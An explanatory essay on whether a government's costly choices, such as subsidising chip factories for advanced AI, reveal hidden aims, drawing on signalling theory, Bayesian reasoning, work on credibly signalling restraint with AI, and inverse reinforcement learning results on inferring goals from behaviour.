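# Can a government's costs and choices reveal its hidden aims for advanced AI and other technologies?

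## What it means to infer a government's aims from its costs

Governments rarely state all their reasons for what they do. Observers often try to infer those reasons from a government's costs, meaning what it gives up in order to act. They ask what its leaders must expect or want for the action to be worth it. American analysts argued for decades about what Soviet armaments showed about Soviet intentions. More recently, observers have applied the same reasoning to technology, especially advanced AI, defined here as AI systems that match or exceed human experts across most intellectual work.

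Suppose a government spends tens of billions of dollars on chip factories. Developers need large numbers of chips to train and run AI systems, so an observer may ask whether the country's leaders privately expect AI to become decisive in war or in the economy and are preparing for it. (One argument about the US government's purchase of a tenth of the chipmaker Intel uses similar reasoning.) Such an expectation would be a hidden aim, meaning a goal or expectation that guides a government's choices but that it does not state in public. But chip factories also bring jobs, protect carmakers from shortages and strengthen a government's position in trade talks, so a government with no view about AI might have built the same factories.

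In *Why Did They Do That?* (2015), the international relations scholar O'Mahoney points out that nobody can directly perceive what someone else is thinking. People can introspect about their own reasons, though even that misleads them, but they can infer other people's reasons only from behaviour, including speech. O'Mahoney borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that would make an action sensible and the reason the actor actually had. A leader who signs a cease-fire may want peace, or may want to rest the troops before attacking again. Either reason would make sense of the signature. But an observer who assumes one of them to explain the signature cannot then count the signature as evidence for it. Someone who says that the factories make sense only if the government expects great things of AI, and that the factories therefore prove the expectation, is making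 the same circular argument.

### Capability, belief, aim and plan

A capability is what a government could do with the means it has. A belief is what its leaders think is true or likely. An aim is what they want to bring about or prevent, and a plan is the course of action they have chosen, including what they will do in different circumstances. Everyday talk of "intentions" does not distinguish among these four.

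Capability is easier to observe than belief or aim, so it is easily mistaken for them. A government that built chip factories to please voters can own the same factories as one that built them to win a race in AI. Governments can also share a belief but have different aims. Two governments may both think that AI will be decisive, while one wants to lead and the other wants to slow everybody down, and control over the supply of chips would be useful to either.

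The line between an aim and a plan is finer. Davidson analysed the reason for an action as a desire together with a belief that the action would serve it. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that people have many desires and beliefs on which they never act, and that an intention is something further, a plan that ties them together. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's study of how leaders and intelligence services judge their adversaries, describes "opportunistic" states, which would like a better place in the distribution of power but do not actively seek one, and drop the idea when the costs look high. Such a state has the aim and at most a contingent plan, so an observer who finds no plan has not shown that the aim is missing.

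Aims can also form a chain, each a means to the next. O'Mahoney borrows the example of an American tariff on cars, whose purposes run from fewer Japanese imports to higher prices for domestic cars, the survival of the industry, the national interest, the defeat of communism and, finally, peace for one's soul in the hereafter. Evidence about an early aim in the chain need not settle a question about a later one. A leaked memorandum showing that officials wanted more chips made at home would leave open whether they had considered AI at all. A government may also act only because several reasons together favour the action, in which case it has no single aim to find.

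Inferring a government's aim is also difficult because a government consists of many people. Legislators may vote for a subsidy for different reasons, and the officials who administer it may have others. Sometimes there may be no settled aim to find. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* discusses the Chinese Communist Party's stated goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century. The phrase could mean modern equipment, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or a military that operates worldwide, and according to the article, even senior party officials may not know which. A claim about a government's aim is therefore best understood as a claim about the people whose agreement the action needed.

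### What a government can pay with

Yarhi-Milo counts an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover, or if it severely constrains the state's later decisions. By this definition, the sum a government announces can be far larger than the cost, because the government may recover some of the money. It doesn't get a grant back, but it may get a loan back with interest, and it can sell shares, perhaps at a profit.

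Political cost is the support, reputation or freedom of action, as distinct from money, that a government gives up by acting. It depends on who is acting, since the same subsidy may embarrass a free-market party but please supporters of a party that has always favoured state industry. A government can lose freedom of action without spending anything at the time, for example by signing a treaty or a twenty-year supply contract that binds future ministers.

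A government's costs also include forgone alternatives, meaning whatever the same money, engineers and ministerial attention would otherwise have achieved. These never appear in the accounts, so an observer has to reconstruct them by asking which other options were open. Spending a billion dollars displaces little when a government has a large surplus, but in a year of hospital cuts it displaces something that leaders could see and had to defend giving up.

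Observers look at costs because, as Yarhi-Milo explains, states with benign and malign intentions can equally take an action that costs nothing, so observers cannot use it to distinguish between them. A costly action is not necessarily informative either, since both kinds of state may have good reason to bear the cost. Cronk gives anthropologists a similar warning in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*: some honest signals cost little, and some of the costs that signallers bear do nothing to keep them honest. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals about AI into four mechanisms by when and how the sender bears the cost. Signalling theory is needed to judge whether any of these mechanisms separates one aim from another.

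### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals from indices, a more useful distinction for observers than the one between cheap and expensive. He combined the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people present themselves in daily life with Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. A signal is something an actor says or does to create an impression, and a dishonest actor can often produce it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that is informative because it is hard to fake, whether or not the actor meant to inform anyone. Jack Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes indices as too costly, or too integral to the actor's nature, to fake.

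Snyder also equates the pair with what scholars now call "cheap talk" and "costly signals". That equation is incomplete for the present question, because a costly signal is an action that a government wants others to see and believe, and whose cost makes it less attractive to a government that lacks the aim it suggests. A government with a hidden aim usually wants to conceal it, and has no reason to send a signal that would reveal it. So an observer looking for hidden aims is mostly looking for leakage, meaning things a government does because its purpose requires them but would rather nobody noticed.

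*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles on judgement written for CIA analysts, includes an exercise in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* on whether Iraq would retaliate after American forces bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. The evidence in the exercise is invented. A public statement by Saddam Hussein is worthless as evidence, because he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten to strike and then do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are much more useful. Although they cost very little, they are more likely if Iraq is preparing something, because retaliation would need them.

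The government means everyone to see the total cost of the chip factories. A clause giving the defence ministry first call on their output would be better evidence of a hidden aim if ministers had presented the programme as job creation. Even then, the clause could reflect an ordinary worry about wartime supplies rather than an aim for AI.

A behaviour is an index of a government's aims only if the observer has a theory that connects the two. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. Someone who believes that leaders start foreign wars to distract from trouble at home will treat riots in a rival's capital as an index of aggression, and one that the rival is unlikely to manipulate. Any index may also lose its value once the government learns that others are watching it. Heuer's chapter suggests that analysts rate each piece of evidence by how easily someone could conceal or fake it, and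 by who would gain from doing so. It adds that analysts should not dismiss deception merely because they have seen no sign of it, since a competent deceiver leaves few signs. This is sound advice, but an observer who takes every missing clue as proof of good concealment can never be shown to be wrong. The chapter therefore allows analysts to drop the idea of deception if they have searched for it systematically and found nothing.

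### Weighing an action with Bayes's rule

How far should an action move an observer's opinion? The answer from probability theory is Bayes's rule, which is simplest when stated in odds:

odds of the aim after seeing the action = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the action if the hidden aim exists, divided by its probability if the aim does not exist. The odds before come from the base rate, which is how common such an aim is in comparable cases, before anyone considers the details of this one. (Actions have base rates too: how often do governments subsidise chip factories anyway?)

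Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 households in a town are secretly planning to move abroad, and a neighbour puts on a new roof. If 10 percent of leavers do this to get a better price for the house, and 8 percent of stayers do it because their roofs have worn out, there will be 5 new roofs among the leavers and 76 among the stayers. The likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 8, or 1.25, so the roof raises the chance that this neighbour is leaving from 5 percent to about 6. Now suppose that the neighbour instead asks the school for copies of the children's records, which 60 percent of leavers do and 2 percent of stayers. That makes 30 leavers and 19 stayers, a likelihood ratio of 30, and a chance of about 61 percent. The request is much stronger evidence than the roof, even though it costs only a stamp and the roof costs a year's salary.

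A very expensive action can thus have a ratio near 1. High cost makes an action rarer, but if it does so in the same proportion for governments with and without the hidden aim, the ratio does not change. If only one government in a hundred would spend so much on chips, whether or not it had a hidden aim, the spending would be surprising, but an observer could infer nothing about the aim from it.

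The absence of an action is also evidence. If the neighbour never writes to the school, the chance of a move falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent, because most people who move would have written. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* similarly says that the preparations an adversary's army has not made for an attack may matter more than those it has.

The chapter's central idea, the "diagnosticity" of evidence, is the likelihood ratio described without using that term. A high temperature is strong evidence that a patient is ill but weak evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause it. Heuer wants the analyst to ask, for each hypothesis, how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. He says most people skip this step. They pick a favourite explanation, notice how much evidence fits it, and miss that most of the same evidence fits the others.

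The probability that a government would take the same action without the hidden aim is the neglected half of the ratio, and also the harder half to estimate. A government without that aim might be worried about jobs, worried about shortages, looking for a bargaining chip, or all of these. The probability is an average over these situations, weighted by how common each is, so an observer who forgets a common one will make the ratio too high. Combining clues can also make it too high, because their ratios can be multiplied only if the clues are independent of each other given the aim. A subsidy, a tariff and a tax credit that all came out of one law are closer to one clue than to three.

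Base rates for hidden aims are mostly guesswork, because nobody has a record of what governments secretly expected. Bayes' rule is still useful for working out how strong the evidence for a claim would need to be. An observer who starts by giving the hidden aim a one-in-twenty chance needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the aim exists as if it doesn't, just to reach even odds.

### What would count as success

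An inference of this kind succeeds if the judgement is correct, the observer holds it with the right confidence, and ordinary motives would not have been just as likely to produce the action. A correct judgement is not enough because the leaders may have expected AI to be decisive but built the factories to create jobs. The observer would then be right about their belief but wrong about why they acted. Confidence is right if it matches how often the observer's judgements prove true over many cases, so about seven in ten of those held at 70 percent confidence should be correct.

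Some scholars think it is hopeless to infer the aims of great powers. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither the domestic characteristics of states nor their behaviour is a reliable basis for judging their intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. O'Mahoney, writing about reasons in general, thinks blanket scepticism is too extreme a reaction to imperfect evidence, since no empirical claim is certain. Rosato's objection has force against confident conclusions, which are its target. It has less force against an observer who claims only to have raised the estimated probability of a given aim from 5 percent to 15, though that observer should also admit that 15 percent is a weak basis for policy.

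Checking whether an inference about a government's aims was right takes evidence beyond the action itself. Archives opened decades later can show what leaders told each other, but they do not settle what those leaders intended. Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports and still did not assess whether the observers in them had judged correctly, because that would have meant first establishing what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union believed their own intentions to be. O'Mahoney argues that people are not systematically more truthful about their reasons in private. Secret weapons programmes that later came to light are useful because the aim is now known, so researchers can check which clues pointed to it at the time. For the neglected half of the ratio, which is how likely the same action would be without a hidden aim, the best evidence is records of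 how often governments pay for factories, tariffs and shares when nobody suspects them of hiding anything.

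## Signalling theory: when a cost separates one aim from another

Signalling theory helps estimate how often a government without a hidden aim would have taken the same action, by working out when such a government would find it too costly.

The theory began as an account of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who want able workers but cannot observe ability. Employers may not observe it for some time even after hiring someone, as Spence added in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981), so they rely on imperfect indicators such as education. In the standard model, which *Signaling to Experts* extends to employers with some skill in judging applicants directly, education is pure waste. It can still show employers who is able, as long as it is more costly for less productive workers.

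Suppose a degree raises a graduate's lifetime pay by 10. The degree costs an able student 6 in money and effort, and would cost a weaker student 13. Only the able student enrols, so employers are right to pay graduates more, even if the university taught them nothing. If easier courses cut the weaker student's cost to 9, both would enrol and employers could no longer infer ability from a degree. In signalling models, an actor's type is the private characteristic that the observer wants to learn, which here is ability. Types separate when they act differently, so that the act reveals the type, and pool when they act alike.

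According to the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Spence later described another kind of signal, whose cost depends on what happens afterwards. For example, a manufacturer that offers a guarantee pays only if the product fails, so the guarantee costs it very little if its products are good. Students of foreign policy already knew a similar idea from Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s, according to Reiter's *Introduction* (2025) to a book on the subject, Schelling suggested that the United States could make its threats to fight for distant interests more credible by tying its own hands.

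James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) includes both kinds of signal in a model of disputes between states. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which uses money they can't recover whatever they do next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that they will suffer at home if they back down, which political scientists call an audience cost. In the model's equilibria, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real crisis.

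### The separating condition

Imagine a chip factory that costs a government 8, counting both money and political cost. The factory is worth 12 to a government that expects AI to be decisive (a "believer") and 6 to one that does not (a "sceptic"). Building would leave the believer 4 better off and the sceptic 2 worse off, so only the believer builds. An observer who knew these numbers could infer the expectation from the factory. The types separate because the cost lies between the two values:

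value to the sceptic < cost < value to the believer

Suppose the factory also provides jobs and supply security worth 4 to each government, which makes it worth 16 to the believer and 10 to the sceptic. Both values now exceed the cost of 8, so both governments build and the observer learns nothing, even though the values still differ by 6. A factory costing 13 would separate the types again, but one costing 20 would not, since neither government would build it. The observer can therefore tell the types apart only if the cost falls between what each would be willing to pay.

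The observer also needs to know quite precisely how much the government values the ordinary benefits. At a cost of 8, the types separate if jobs and supply security are worth 1 to the government and pool if they are worth 3. Few outsiders could estimate a government's concern for jobs that closely.

Suppose instead that the observer knows only that half of all governments value the jobs at 4 and the other half at nothing, whatever they think about AI. Every believer builds, but only the half of sceptics who value the jobs do. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an observer who initially gave a 5 percent chance that the government was a believer should raise it to between 9 and 10 percent after seeing it build.

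A cheaper choice within the same project may be more informative. Suppose the government can add a production line that makes only chips for training AI systems. The line costs 3 and creates no extra jobs. It is worth 5 to the believer and 1 to the sceptic, so only the believer adds it, although both built the factory. For the same reason, a request for school records was better evidence of a planned move than a new roof.

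A sceptical government may gain from being taken for a believer. Suppose investors or foreign rivals would then treat it more favourably, and this was worth 3 to it. Even the original factory, without any jobs, would be worth 9 to the sceptic, so it would have a reason to build at a cost of 8. Anyone using a signalling model has to rule out this kind of imitation before treating an action as evidence.

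Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, quotes Fearon's earlier remark that mobilisation conveys information only if it carries a cost that "affects low-resolve more than high-resolve states". But mobilisation also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive to the state that mobilises. In Slantchev's model, where mobilising both sinks costs and ties hands, bluffing reappears.

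In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory and another may challenge it. Only the challenger knows how much it values the territory, and the defender considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In one numerical example, challengers with values above about 0.42 mobilise and would fight if the defender resisted. Those between 0.33 and 0.42 also mobilise but would back down. The rest do nothing. Seeing mobilisation raises the defender's estimate of the chance that the challenger would fight from 58 to 87 percent, and the defender gives up the territory. All the challengers who would fight mobilise, as do about a fifth of those who would not, so the likelihood ratio is a little under 5. This is good evidence, though far from the perfect separation in Fearon's model. Like mobilisation, a chip factory has practical uses beyond signalling, so an observer should expect results more like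 Slantchev's.

### Four kinds of cost

In Fearon's two signals, a government incurs either a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, or a tied-hands cost in the future, only if it breaks its word. Quek noticed that the timing of a cost is separate from whether it depends on the government's later conduct. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost, two of which Fearon had not named. The table adds an example of each from technology policy.

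| | Cost does not depend on later conduct | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Government pays now** | *Sunk cost:* a grant to a chipmaker that the government cannot reclaim | *Reducible cost:* a stockpile of minerals, bought before threatening to cut off a rival's chips |
| **Government pays later** | *Installment cost:* the yearly running costs of a national AI computing centre | *Tied-hands cost:* compensation that the government will owe to companies if it abandons a promised programme |

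Pure sunk costs are rare. The grant in the table usually leaves a factory behind, and owning the factory changes what the government will want to do later. Altman and Quek (2024) examined whether states "burn money" to show their resolve. According to a later summary by Brandon Yoder, they found that reducible costs are far more common.

Installment costs can be larger than the original outlay. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the special infrastructure for nuclear weapons at existing airbases cost 384 million dollars in total, while Quek estimates that maintaining a single base costs about 260 million dollars a year. But future payments are weaker evidence if the government can stop making them. An observer can be fairly sure that a government will keep paying if stopping would be even more expensive, as with a structure that nobody can cheaply dismantle.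 A computing centre's budget is easier to cut, perhaps at the next election.

A tied-hands cost may never appear in the accounts. If the government keeps its promise to the companies, it pays no compensation. The promise can still be good evidence of commitment, because it would be expensive for a government that planned to abandon the programme.

Reducible costs are the most useful kind for someone looking for hidden aims, because a government gains little from incurring them unless it goes ahead with what it is preparing. Quek gives the example of bomb shelters, which cost money at once but reduce the losses if war comes. A government can also prepay a cost it would face anyway, for example by buying weapons early, or take an unpopular step, such as raising taxes for defence, that voters will forgive if the danger turns out to be real. The stockpiled minerals in the table work like the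 shelters. If the government cuts off its rival's chips and the rival stops selling it minerals in return, the stockpile makes up for some of the loss.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. These steps did nothing to improve the chances of winning a war, but they would have made one less costly. The hospital report was one of three pieces of intelligence that reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. (In Quek's own survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that made a threat more credible even when they were low.)

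Such preparations have innocent explanations too. A government builds shelters if it plans to attack, but also if it fears that someone else will. It may stockpile minerals because it expects its rival to cut off supplies first. The preparations show that the government takes the possibility of conflict seriously, but not who it expects to start one.

Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale, doubts signalling theory's suggestion that costly actions indicate resolve. In *Dynamic Screening*, Reich predicts that resolved states will not bother with sunk costs and audience costs, so other countries will see a choice to invest in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. If so, an expensive public display of commitment to AI could come from a government that was still unsure.

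### When a government wants to conceal its aim

In the models so far, the type with the aim wants others to recognise it, as the able student wants employers to see the degree. An observer should expect something different from a type that wants to hide its aim.

Only a believer would build the factory that costs 8 and creates no jobs. But if rivals who saw it would respond with export controls (legal restrictions on selling a technology abroad), and the believer would lose 6 as a result, building would leave the believer 2 worse off. Neither the believer nor the sceptic would then build. The believer would have hidden its aim by avoiding the action that would reveal it, and an observer who took the missing factory as evidence of scepticism would be mistaken.

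The believer could also hide by choosing an action with a good cover story. If the factory brings jobs and supply security worth 4, sceptics build it as well, and rivals have no particular reason to respond. The believer gains 8. It would even pay a little more for the cover, perhaps by placing the plant in a region with high unemployment. If this raised the cost to 9, both types would still build, and an observer would learn less from this factory than from the one without jobs, even though it cost more. If the cover raised the cost above 10, sceptics would stop building, so building the factory would reveal a believer.

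A government with something to hide will therefore look for projects that ordinary motives can also explain. It cannot hide every step this way, because some, such as the special production line, may be necessary for the hidden aim and pointless without it. The government must then choose between taking a step that others might notice and giving up part of what it wants.

Brandon Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes two ways a rising state may hide goals that conflict with those of a stronger one. It may cooperate until it has the power to stop, or it may act on its goals but attribute its actions to a goal that matters little to the other side. Nazi Germany, for example, presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans. Yoder also discusses China's claims in the South China Sea, which have at least four plausible motives: natural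 resources, regional military power, control over shipping, and national identity. The United States has much more reason to worry about shipping than about identity, so China would have an incentive to stress identity whatever its real motive. A government that cared only about identity would also stress it, so doing so does not show that identity is a pretext.

### Opposite reasons to mislead

In what Yoder calls reassurance, a state tries to convince another that their goals are compatible, so that the other will not oppose it. It therefore has reason to understate how far their goals conflict. In coercive bargaining, a state has reason to overstate the conflict, because it wants to convince the other that it cares too much about a disputed issue to give way.

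A government can understate or exaggerate what it expects from AI when it describes the same chip programme. A government that feared export controls would describe its factories as a source of jobs, so an observer should suspect that it expects more from AI than it admits. A government that wanted concessions in a dispute over chip supplies might announce that AI would determine the course of the century and that it would do whatever was necessary to lead. An observer should suspect that this government expects less from AI than it claims.

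Yoder gives conditions that help distinguish the two situations. A state has reason to reassure others when they are unsure of its goals, when those goals do not conflict with theirs so badly that waiting is pointless, and when they could still protect themselves in a way that hurts it. If nobody can hold a state back, it gains more by appearing determined. In Yoder's account, China first played down the urgency of its claims on Taiwan and in the South China Sea, then stressed its willingness to fight for them as its rise slowed and others came to see its goals as incompatible with American ones.

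But governments often reassure and bargain at the same time. A state may press its claims on one issue while reassuring the same rival about another. Even a threat needs some reassurance, because a rival that expects to be punished either way has no reason to give in. Outside observers will often be unable to tell whether a government is bargaining or reassuring, so they will not know in which direction to correct what it says.

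Bargaining also gives a state that wants concessions a reason to be honest about which issue it values most, since it could otherwise win concessions on the wrong one. Tying hands is also easier in bargaining than in reassurance, because voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat but are less likely to punish one who breaks a promise of restraint to a foreign rival. Reassuring steps such as cutting military forces can leave a state vulnerable, so even a peaceful state may refuse to take them.

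### Signals about the use of advanced AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Quek's four kinds of cost to the question of whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining what they call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across all forms of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. They are not at all sure that AI could provide this advantage, but a rival's fear of it might be dangerous anyway.

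They identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that costs that look large today may be trivial compared with what a government could gain once it had the advantage. A fine of a hundred billion dollars would hardly restrain a country whose economy AI had multiplied. The type-shift problem is that leaders are replaced, and the aims of those who stay change. A rival may correctly believe that today's president is restrained but still worry about the next one, or about how such power would change the current one.

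The power-shift problem also affects what can be inferred from spending on chip factories. A government that privately expected AI to bring it lasting dominance should be willing to pay far more than one that wanted jobs and secure supplies. Spending that ordinary motives could justify is therefore weak evidence that a government expects dominance. If it could easily spend more without alarming anyone but doesn't, that is some evidence that it doesn't expect dominance.

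The formal appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* analyses a game between two states. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses a signal, and State B sees it and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. For illustration, suppose war has a payoff of −5 for each side, exploiting the advantage has a payoff of 20 for an aggressive A and 0 for a restrained one, and continued peace has a payoff of 0 for both.

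Suppose A tries to reassure B by sinking costs. A restrained A would pay up to 5, the amount it saves by avoiding the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 25, because it avoids the war and also gets to exploit its advantage. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would. In Spence's model, the able student finds education easier and so has more reason to get it. Here the restrained government, which B hopes to identify, has less reason to pay, so no sunk cost can separate the two types. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A owes them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

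Tying hands works differently, because A agrees to a penalty that it incurs only if it exploits the advantage. If the penalty is below 20, an aggressive A agrees to it, waits, and then exploits the advantage anyway. If the penalty is 20 or more, even an aggressive A gains nothing by exploiting the advantage. Both types then agree to the penalty, neither exploits the advantage, and B has no reason to fight. Reducible costs can have the same effect if A pays first and gets the money back only by holding back.

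In this solution the types pool, so B can predict what A will do but learns nothing about what A wants. The types separate only if an aggressive A is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused (because B might catch up, for instance) that it would rather fight at once. In this example, the penalty would also have to be at least 25, so that an aggressive A would prefer an early war to promising restraint and then breaking that promise. A successful commitment to restraint is therefore usually poor evidence of restrained aims.

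A penalty that large is also hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with them.

The appendix treats a change of type as a probability that a restrained A becomes aggressive before it gains the advantage. B then holds off only if

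probability of the change ≤ cost of war to B ÷ cost to B of A exploiting its advantage

If B would lose 5 from war and 50 from being exploited, a chance of more than 10 percent that A will turn aggressive is enough to make B fight. This assumes that A would break its promise if it turned aggressive. If the penalty for breaking the promise were larger than even an aggressive government's gain, a change of leaders would make no difference. The problem is therefore most serious when B relies on the character of A's present leaders, or when the penalty is only just large enough to restrain them.

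Patell and Guest's main reply to these difficulties is that the game assumes too much. B is certain that A will gain the advantage, but a real rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, given that the ones before it are true. The overall danger is then 12.5 percent, slightly above the 10 percent at which B would fight in the example above. A signal that lowered only the last of the three chances, from 50 percent to just under 40 percent, would be enough to prevent the war. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, so the reassurance would not have to last forever.

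They also suggest combining several measures, since none would be enough alone. Regular diplomacy could help with the type-shift problem by giving rivals fresh evidence about American aims. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over decisions to use force, or have AI developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. Some of these measures would have ordinary benefits, which raises the same problem as the jobs in the chip factory. Patell and Guest point out that spending money to get AI systems to follow such documents would be a weak signal by itself, because developers and governments want that anyway.

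Their more speculative proposals would create a material penalty. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But they might be worth too little to restrain a government with so much to gain, and a government strong enough to destroy its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back. The most ambitious proposals would try to make an attack impossible, for instance with weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would then need a way to check that the United States had not secretly built weapons without this limit.

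A government's gesture of restraint can also reveal something unintentionally. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to reassure others, rivals might conclude that the US government knew about new AI capabilities, and might then speed up their own programmes.

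## Why a single choice fits many aims

The signalling examples assumed that an observer knew what a factory was worth to each type of government. Outsiders rarely know this, so they have to infer it from what the government chooses when other options are open. Economists call this method revealed preference and have studied it since 1938, when Paul Samuelson introduced the theory behind it. If a shopper buys tea when coffee would have cost no more, an economist concludes that the shopper likes tea at least as much.

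A single purchase rules out few aims. If a government pays 8 for a chip factory, an observer learns that it expected benefits worth at least 8. Jobs might account for all 8, or supply security for 5 and AI for 3, or AI for all 8. In *Essence of Decision*, a book about the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison claimed more generally that an imaginative analyst can always list many goals that a given pattern of activity would serve as well as possible (quoted in Wikipedia's *Rationality theorem*).

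Several choices made at different prices can contradict an explanation. Suppose a factory costs 2 and a hospital costs 1, and a government builds 4 factories and 2 hospitals for 10. It could have built 2 factories and 4 hospitals for 8, so it seems to prefer the plan with more factories. The next year the prices are reversed, and the government builds 2 factories and 4 hospitals for 10, although 4 factories and 2 hospitals would have cost 8. If more of either is always better, no fixed set of values can explain both years.

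In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a list of purchases at known prices contains no such contradiction, even one that runs through several purchases, then at least one consistent set of values explains the whole list. Many other sets usually explain it too. These values only rank collections of goods and don't include the reasons for wanting them. A government that builds more factories when they become cheaper passes the test whether it wants them for jobs, supply security or AI.

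A government's reasons matter because observers want to know what it will do next. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trading, whose effects depend on why investors trade. Similarly, an observer might know everything a government has spent on chips but not whether it would stop spending if unemployment fell.

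Identification is the question of whether the data could, even in principle, distinguish one explanation from another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines the test as whether an infinite, exhaustive record of choices would contain enough information to recover the goal, or one that leads to the same behaviour. If it would not, more data of the same kind cannot help. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know the actor's real preferences, but *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to imitate the behaviour, because a wrong goal that reproduces it is enough.

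### Separating belief from value

Suppose a confident government thinks a chip programme has a 0.8 chance of success and values success at 10. A doubtful government gives the programme a 0.08 chance but values success at 100. Multiplying chance by value gives 8 for both, so each government would pay up to 8. Only the doubtful government thinks success would transform its position, and it doesn't expect to succeed. An observer who saw one of them pay 8 could not tell whether it was the confident government or the doubtful one.

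A further choice could distinguish the two governments. Suppose that, for 3 more, either can add equipment that would let the plant make ordinary chips if the programme failed, and that this fallback would be worth 5 in that case. The confident government sees a 20% chance of failure, so the fallback is worth only 1 to it and it declines. The doubtful government pays, because it sees a 92% chance of failure, which makes the fallback worth 4.6. To tell them apart this way, the observer has to know how much each government values the fallback and assume that neither would pay extra to avoid risk.

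*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker hand in which calling a bet could serve opposite aims. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Observers could learn more about her aim by watching what she did when she already knew Bob's cards, because they would then know what she believed about his hand.

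Mistaken beliefs can also make a cost misleading. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. This doesn't show that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. If a chip programme ends up costing twice its budget, the final bill is similarly weak evidence of what the programme was worth to the government at the start. The relevant cost is the one leaders expected when they could still have turned the programme down.

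### When the actor may be making mistakes

Alice is competent in both versions of the story, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns actors whose competence is unknown. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries to infer goals from behaviour. They divide a person into a goal and a "planner", which turns the goal into actions and includes every bias and error. They also assume, unrealistically, that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

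Even this does not determine the goal. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. A person who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it. A government that builds chip factories may want to lead in AI, or it may want to fall behind but plan extremely badly.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, gives little reason to reject the second explanation, because it is almost as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write out an explanation. A programmer could turn the sensible explanation into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the planner, so the two programs would be almost equally long in any reasonable programming language. An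 explanation in which the person wants nothing and only follows a fixed list of responses is also very short.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than these empty ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. They offer this only as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The result about opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture.

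What rules out the absurd explanation is an assumption that people usually do things that serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative", and observers cannot get it from behaviour alone. It also enters any likelihood ratio, because

probability of the action given the aim = sum over planners of (probability of the action given the aim and that planner × probability of that planner)

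An observer cannot calculate this without some view of how well the government turns aims into actions.

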